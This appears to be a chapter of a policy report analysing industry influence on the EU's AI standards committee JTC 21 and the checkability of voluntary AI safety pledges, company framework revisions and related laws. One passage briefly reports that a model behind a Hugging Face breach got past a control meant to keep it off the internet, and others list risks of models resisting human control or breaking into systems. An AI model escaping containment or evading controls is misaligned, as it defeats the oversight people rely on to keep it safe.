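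In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure because the work was so late. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of "already-active experts" would finish the six most delayed drafts. If the public enquiry on a draft went well, there would be no formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The working groups would still see each draft before the enquiry.

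Experts who are already active are more likely to have an employer that pays for their time, so the change probably favoured companies. Postponing comments also means that a critic who is right about a weak clause may have to wait for the next version.

### Counting the members of JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, tried to compile one for its report *Bias baked in* (2025). It identified 143 people, mostly by searching LinkedIn for users who said they worked on the committee.

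| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55% of the experts Corporate Europe Observatory identified. Consultants and company staff may well be keener than others to advertise such work on LinkedIn, though the Observatory saw no reason to think its method favoured any group. The Commission said the committee had more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the search missed 57 of them, and the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 68%.

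JTC 21's secretariat did not answer Corporate Europe Observatory's request for a membership list. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority, and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that more civil society experts were taking part than in other product safety standards.

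The European Commission gave a different picture in its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had sent out in March 2025, which found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

The questionnaire is hard to assess because only members can see its results and the Commission gave no response rate. People who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Some of the "independents" may also be consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory grouped with industry. Both sources are consistent with companies and consultancies holding roughly half the seats, but neither supports a more precise figure.

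Neither source shows that the largest technology companies dominate by numbers. Corporate Europe Observatory found 11 current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google, or 8% of its sample. Its case against these companies rests mainly on interviews, several of them anonymous. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries voice very similar opinions in a meeting, then realising that they all had the same line manager.

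A company can join the national standards body of every country where it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation's leader must present the position agreed nationally, but can influence that position beforehand. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 members of the national AI committee came from industry, and in Britain only two of 89 members came from civil society.

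Readers would learn little about who writes the standards from even a perfect membership list. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. It would be more useful to know who those writers are and who pays them.

### What outsiders may know

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the committee's minutes and working documents, and the names of participating consultants' clients.

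The Commission replied that it did not have the affiliations. The members' platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them. The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes are not part of EU law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from selling standards.

Corporate Europe Observatory made the secrecy sound slightly stricter than it is. It quoted a code of conduct that commits participants to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants", but the full sentence applies only to information missing from the official minutes and allows disclosure with consent. The minutes are not public, so the exception for minuted information does not help outsiders much.

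On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) states that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews finished standards. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open and suggested several ways to do so.

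The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, so it does not settle whether companies have too much influence inside JTC 21. The committee still fails the most important part of test D, on disclosure, because readers cannot find out whether the person who proposed a clause works for a company that the clause would affect.

### Expertise, time and travel money

The usual defence of industry's large role is that companies know how AI systems work and will have to apply the standards. This is true, and a committee without them might write rules that nobody could follow. The Commission also pointed out that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to JTC 21 would exclude every provider of AI systems.

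The need for expertise is a reason to include companies, but not to conceal who employs the experts or whom the consultants represent. The Commission could press for disclosure without adopting the rule that would exclude AI companies. Engineers also have no special expertise in some of the decisions, such as how much bias is acceptable in software that screens job applicants. Gornet (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, goes further and argues that standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights at all, because violations depend so much on context that a judge must decide them.

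A second defence is that outsiders are free to take part, but few do because they lack time and money. Anyone in a member country can comment during the public enquiry without joining a standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But commenting on a draft is much easier than following the work for years. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and one person from a nonprofit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

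The EU pays for some outsiders to attend. It gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year and the consumer group ANEC €1.37 million, for work on standards of every kind, not only AI. A separate programme has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts on digital standards, or about €7,800 each, which would pay for several trips but not for a year's work.

The groups have had some success. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC and ANEC lead the one on inclusiveness. But none of these groups can vote on the finished drafts.

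Industry may have a large share of the participants because its critics cannot afford to come, even if no company has excluded anyone. The text may still end up biased, as in Holman and Bruner's model of selection. Paying outsiders to take part would help in either case, so the EU does not need to prove capture first.

### Late standards and a later law

JTC 21 missed the Commission's August 2025 deadline for the standards, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The first standard written to support the Act, EN 18286 on quality management, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it "harmonized" but does not say that the Commission has cited it. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from about the same time, marks it "Not Harmonized".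 Following the standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it. A data sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the risk management standard as still in development.

Meanwhile, the EU postponed many of the duties on high-risk AI systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before those duties were due to begin. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. For AI in certain products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys, the date is 2 August 2028.

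Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately slowing the work. A dispute over whether to adopt an international standard delayed work on quality management by more than a year. But the subject is new and difficult, and committees that work by consensus are slow even when every member wants to finish. The delay fits the eighth warning sign only if companies sought it, and no documentary evidence shows that they did.

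The EU nearly gave companies on the standards committee a stronger reason to work slowly. Under an earlier proposal, the start of the companies' duties would have depended on whether the standards were ready, so they could have postponed those duties by delaying the standards. The final law sets fixed dates, which removes most of that incentive, although a company might still hope that another missed deadline would lead to another extension.

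### Four bodies compared

| Sign or test | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | JTC 21 | NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Funder chooses questions, people or wording | Yes, openly | Partly: companies can't earmark money, but have had board seats | Partly: companies supply many experts, but the Commission sets the topics | NIST sets the work |
| 7. Appears when binding law is near | Yes | No | Yes, but to help apply the law | Weakly: it followed a presidential order on AI |
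| 8. Opposes binding law or offers a substitute | Says it does not lobby; its practices are voluntary | Offers voluntary guidance | No, though its delays helped to postpone duties | Offers voluntary guidance |
| 9. Members that break its rules suffer nothing | Its assessment report sets no rules | No known penalties | Does not apply: governments enforce the Act | Does not apply |
| B. No single company in control | Passes, but its members control it together | Probably passes | Passes | Passes |
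| D. Disclosure | Says that members pay, but not how much each gives | States its terms for company money | Fails on who employs its experts | Names its members |

The Forum shows the most warning signs, but they matter less than JTC 21's failure on disclosure. Readers can discount the Forum's reports as industry opinion, but they can't do the same with a clause in a European standard if they don't know who wrote it, and that clause may have legal effect.

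### Comparing a draft with the final text

The most direct way to look for a company's influence is to compare successive versions of a document for changes in definitions, numerical limits, who carries out a test, and verbs. In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and only meeting requirements helps a company earn the presumption of conformity. A standards expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that lobbying by technology companies had often limited international AI standards to recommendations.

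The next step is to find out who asked for each change and whether it would save them money. Many changes are innocent, such as those that correct an error in the draft, so it helps to check whether anyone without a financial interest also asked for them.

The best-documented example in European AI standards concerns the word "risk". According to the same expert, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to use ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, as the quality management standard under the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for that subject.

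The Commission compared the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 with the Act and found that the standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects many disabled applicants. Fixing it would cost €2 million, and the company expects to lose €500,000 in fines and sales if it does nothing. A manager who considers only the risk to the company could decide to leave the tool alone. Under the Act's definition, the harm to the applicants counts even if it costs the company nothing.

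The European Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable. JTC 21 agreed to review it line by line, keep the parts that fitted and write the rest from scratch, which produced EN 18286. The companies that reportedly wanted the international text did not get it, which is some evidence against capture of the European process. It is weaker evidence that the committee itself was not captured, because the Commission's objection may have decided the outcome.

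The example also does not show that anyone chose the international definition to weaken European law. ISO/IEC 42001 is older than the Act, and standards for managing organisations commonly treat risk as something that happens to the organisation. The expert said nobody had challenged the definition at the international level until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law.

An outsider could check the risk management standard in a similar way, by saving the draft that goes to public enquiry and comparing it with the published version to see what changed. If the Commission cites the standard, an annex will show which clause is meant to satisfy which part of the Act, so the outsider can see whether a legal duty has become only a recommendation. To find out who asked for a change, they would also need the comments and the names of the commenters' employers, which CEN and CENELEC could publish with the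 standard.

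## Voluntary safety commitments by AI companies

An AI company that breaks a voluntary safety commitment has usually broken no law, whereas it risks a fine if it breaks the EU's AI Act. Governments have relied on these commitments anyway. AI companies signed one set with the White House in July 2023 and another at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In autumn 2026 they signed two more, the White House accord of 29 September and the Paris Call of 9 November.

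A pledge can improve companies' reputations without changing what they do. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, for example, apparently did not reduce its members' pollution. It is therefore worth checking whether outsiders could tell if a company broke its pledge.

### What makes a pledge checkable

An outsider can check a pledge properly if it has five features:

- a named act, so that people can agree on whether the company did it;
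- a date by which the company must do it;
- a measure of how well the company must do it;
- a checker, who can see the evidence and does not answer to the company;
- a consequence if the company fails.

"We will invest in cybersecurity" has almost none of these five features, since any spending would satisfy it. A promise would have all five if it said that a firm chosen by a regulator will spend four weeks in June trying to steal a model's files and will publish the result, and that the company will not release the model if the theft succeeds.

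| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named act | Some, such as reporting on new models | Publish a safety framework | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee | Outside testing "where appropriate", alerts about serious incidents |
| Date | None | February 2025, for the framework | None at first; some added in December | None |
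| Measure | None shared | Each company sets its own limits | Minimum standards, still to come | No common risk limits |
| Checker | None named | Outsiders, as appropriate | An auditor the company hires | Outside testers, in some cases |
| Consequence | None | The company promises to stop if it can't keep within its limits | None | None known |

Seven companies signed the 2023 commitments at first, and nine more joined later. Some of the eight promises were fairly specific, such as testing models before release. Another, to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, was so vague that nobody could show a company had broken it.

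The Seoul commitments were better designed. Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company set its own level and judged for itself whether a model had reached it.

The Paris Call is the vaguest of the four. A company that declined all outside testing could say that testing had not been appropriate. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories were six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google and Meta did not sign.

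### The accord of September 2026

The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord with President Trump, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed in 2023, were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the document asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

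1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

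This structure is sensible in principle and resembles the way large companies control their finances, but it is less clear how much it added. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the companies had already adopted several of these practices. The leading laboratories, for example, already had internal controls, but the model behind the Hugging Face breach had got past one that was supposed to keep it off the internet.

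The third layer depends heavily on who the auditor is, and the accord leaves that open. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) reports that Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute welcomed the pledge but objected that the companies wrote the principles and hire the auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not say who is qualified to do an audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm helps to design a company's controls and then audits them. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would profit from strict rules on who may do them, but the gaps are real.

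The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". American consumer law might allow a penalty in some cases, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and falsely claiming to have an independent auditor could count as deception. That would not cover a company that openly admitted it had not hired one.

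The accord also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the government's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance.

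These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, although a company can meet the deadline for an auditor just by signing a contract. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Anthropic and OpenAI could probably count the embedded evaluators they already have as auditors, so the other four companies may have more to do. After the deadline, outsiders should try to find out who each auditor is, what else it sells to the company, which systems it may examine and whether it can publish an unfavourable report.

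### How well companies kept their earlier promises

The best study of compliance with the 2023 commitments is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They used public evidence to score each of the 16 signatories against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. The average score was about 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies that signed in July 2023 generally did better than those that joined later.

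The companies scored worst on their promise to protect model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

The rubric measures what companies disclosed, which can differ greatly from what they did. A company could score zero for testing if it tested every model carefully but published nothing, or score full marks by publishing an excellent testing policy that it ignored. The problem is especially serious for security, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. But it could safely publish an outside auditor's opinion of those defences, so the need for secrecy does not fully excuse a zero. The study is strong evidence that the public often could not verify the promises, but weaker evidence that companies broke them.

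The Seoul commitments produced a clearer result because signatories agreed to publish a specific document, a frontier safety policy, by February 2025. Twenty companies eventually signed. In late 2025, well after the deadline, METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Elon Musk's xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. It said it would finish a revised version within three months, but didn't publish one until August 2025. It faced no penalty, so the ninth warning sign was present.

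Even a commitment to a specific action can be hard to check if its terms are undefined. The 2023 signatories promised to publish reports on significant new models when they released them. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public without a safety report. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", and the company published a report some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but Google maintained that it was honouring them. Both sides could hold their position because the commitments did not say whether an experimental version that anyone can use counts as a release.

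### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. Companies control the frameworks they promised at Seoul and may revise them whenever they like.

| Company and date | Change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Rivals' conduct can change the overall risk |
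| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is no longer one of the severe risks it tracks under the framework | Other policies, such as its rules for users, deal with it better |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Its next level of security no longer has to stop some employees from stealing model weights | Described as a narrower definition of the threat |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Adds harmful manipulation and models that resist human control | New evidence about these risks |
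| Anthropic, February 2026 | Drops its promise to stop training more capable models until adequate safeguards are ready | Stopping alone would not help if rivals continued |

Revisions can also make a policy stricter, as Google DeepMind's did. Policies need revision to stay current, so counting revisions is of little use. It is more useful to check whether a company relaxed a requirement just before it would have had to meet it.

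Anthropic raised that suspicion in May 2025, when it amended its security requirements about a week before announcing that a new model, Claude Opus 4, would need them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, drew public attention to the change. Preventing theft by a skilled insider is very difficult, and Anthropic may have concluded that the old wording promised more than any company could deliver. If so, it should have explained this prominently, because the people relying on the promise had no other way of knowing that Anthropic had weakened it. Greenblatt's criticism is also weak evidence that Redwood's dependence on donors with ties to Anthropic does not stop its staff from criticising the company.

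Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safeguards. Perrigo reported in Time that the new version dropped this commitment, although Anthropic said it would still delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". In return, Anthropic promised regular risk reports and some outside review of them. METR examined these reports in its critical reviews of Anthropic in 2026.

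Measured against the five features, Anthropic's new policy has a better checker than the old one but no longer has a consequence. The old promise was stronger, but Anthropic alone decided whether the condition for pausing had been met. Under the new policy, outsiders learn more about the danger, but nothing obliges the company to stop if they find it. People who mainly want to know what is happening inside Anthropic might reasonably prefer the new policy, but it is clearly a loss for anyone who was counting on the pause.

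OpenAI and Anthropic both said that rivals might not show the same restraint. That is a good argument against unilateral promises, and also an argument for a law that binds everyone. If a company really weakened a promise because of its competitors, it should support rules that would make them keep it too, and outsiders can check whether it does.

### Whether pledges replace law

OpenAI has offered voluntary arrangements as a substitute for binding law, which fits the eighth warning sign. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, it suggested a voluntary partnership between companies and the federal government, combined with relief from state AI laws. That August it asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to treat a company as complying with the state's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency.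 The federal agreements are voluntary, so a company could have met the state's legal requirements by signing one. Newsom signed SB 53 the following month without any such general exemption.

The federal government has also moved from mandatory reporting to voluntary review. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, then signed an order in June 2026 inviting companies to submit models for government review up to 30 days before release. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land, 2026) compares this to Biden's mandatory scheme, but the comparison is loose because Biden's order required reports and did not make companies wait for approval.

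The details of the new review were confidential. In September a coalition asked Trump to release them. The advocacy group ARI published the request as *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). A voluntary scheme is especially hard to judge when it is confidential, because outsiders cannot compare what a company did with what it promised.

It is much harder to establish whether the September accord displaced a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The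 Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the document as a path towards self-regulation.

Some people in and around the government treat the accord as an alternative to law, but Trump opposed new AI rules before anyone signed it. Newsday (2026) reports that he had postponed signing even the voluntary June order because he worried it could weaken America's lead. There would probably have been no federal law even without the accord. Blaming the companies for this would require evidence that a bill had a real chance of passing and that they used the accord to defeat it.

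The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into laws or regulations. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both called it "a start", but Basu (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as "mission accomplished". The companies' letters to legislators in 2027 will be better evidence than remarks at the White House. If the letters cite the accord as a reason to reject state or federal bills, the eighth sign will be plainly present.

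### Pledges that became law

Several governments have turned voluntary pledges into law, which is the best evidence against the idea that pledges replace law. The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, as companies had promised in Seoul, and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act contains similar duties but allows 72 hours for reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice also asks for a safety framework. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's duties bind them either way.

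These laws supply some of what the pledges lacked. SB 53 requires a company that significantly changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which would make quiet revisions much harder. California can also seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the publicity may matter more than the fine.

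The laws also have some of the pledges' weaknesses. SB 53 makes a company follow its own framework but lets it choose most of the content, including how much risk is too much. A company that faces a penalty for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to pause if a model passes a particular test of its ability to help make biological weapons can break the law more easily than one that commits only to "consider appropriate measures". A regulator could prevent such weak commitments by setting minimum standards, but neither the Seoul commitments nor SB 53 gives anyone that job.

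Voluntary commitments may influence law mostly by giving legislators a draft to start from. Because companies influenced that draft, a law based on it will tend to require what they already do. This is a weaker effect than replacing law. Carpenter and Moss would call it weak capture at most, and only if the companies had intended it.

A proposed industry body raises the same issue. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an organisation that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, had suggested in July that it should resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. The discussions began before that month's alarm about AI safety, which is some evidence that they were not just a response to it.

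The financial authority is a private body funded by brokers, but federal law requires most American brokers that deal with the public to belong to it. It can fine or expel them, and a government agency oversees its work. An AI body with the same powers would not show the ninth warning sign. If companies copied the structure without the legal powers, the result would be closer to Responsible Care.

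### Amodei's proposal for a law

In September several heads of AI companies, including Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk, said that AI development needed to slow down. Their proposals relied on cooperation between companies and, to some extent, on government regulation, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. In November Amodei set out what a law should contain in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026):

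- mandatory risk assessments;
- outside testing, and evaluators inside the laboratories;
- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Although Amodei opposes a general pause, the proposal counts against the claim that Anthropic uses pledges to avoid regulation, because it would legally require much of what the company does voluntarily and let the government stop its training runs. It is also what we would expect from a company that had weakened its own promise because its rivals would not match it.

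Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Whether that charge is fair depends on whom the law would bind and who would gain from it. It would bind Anthropic and every other frontier company in the United States. But Anthropic already publishes risk reports and has METR's staff in its offices, so it would have less to change to meet some of the duties than a rival that has never let an evaluator in.

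The waiting period is harder to assess. Suppose Anthropic finishes a much stronger model 60 days before OpenAI finishes an equally strong one. If only Anthropic waits 75 days before using its model to build the next, OpenAI can start 15 days ahead of it. If the law makes both companies wait, Anthropic keeps its 60-day lead. A leading company would therefore prefer a law to a pledge whether it sincerely wanted to slow down or wanted to protect its position. However, Chinese developers would not have to wait, so the law could still reduce Anthropic's lead over them by as much as 75 days.

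The details of a bill would help distinguish these motives. A rule that applied only above a high level of capability would not affect small companies, whereas requiring expensive paperwork from every developer would protect the large ones. Another useful sign would be whether Anthropic kept supporting the bill after legislators added something it disliked, such as larger fines or a longer wait.

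Amodei's support also changes how to judge the groups that Anthropic funds. Public First Action would not pass test C by campaigning for this plan, because its largest known donor wants the same rules.
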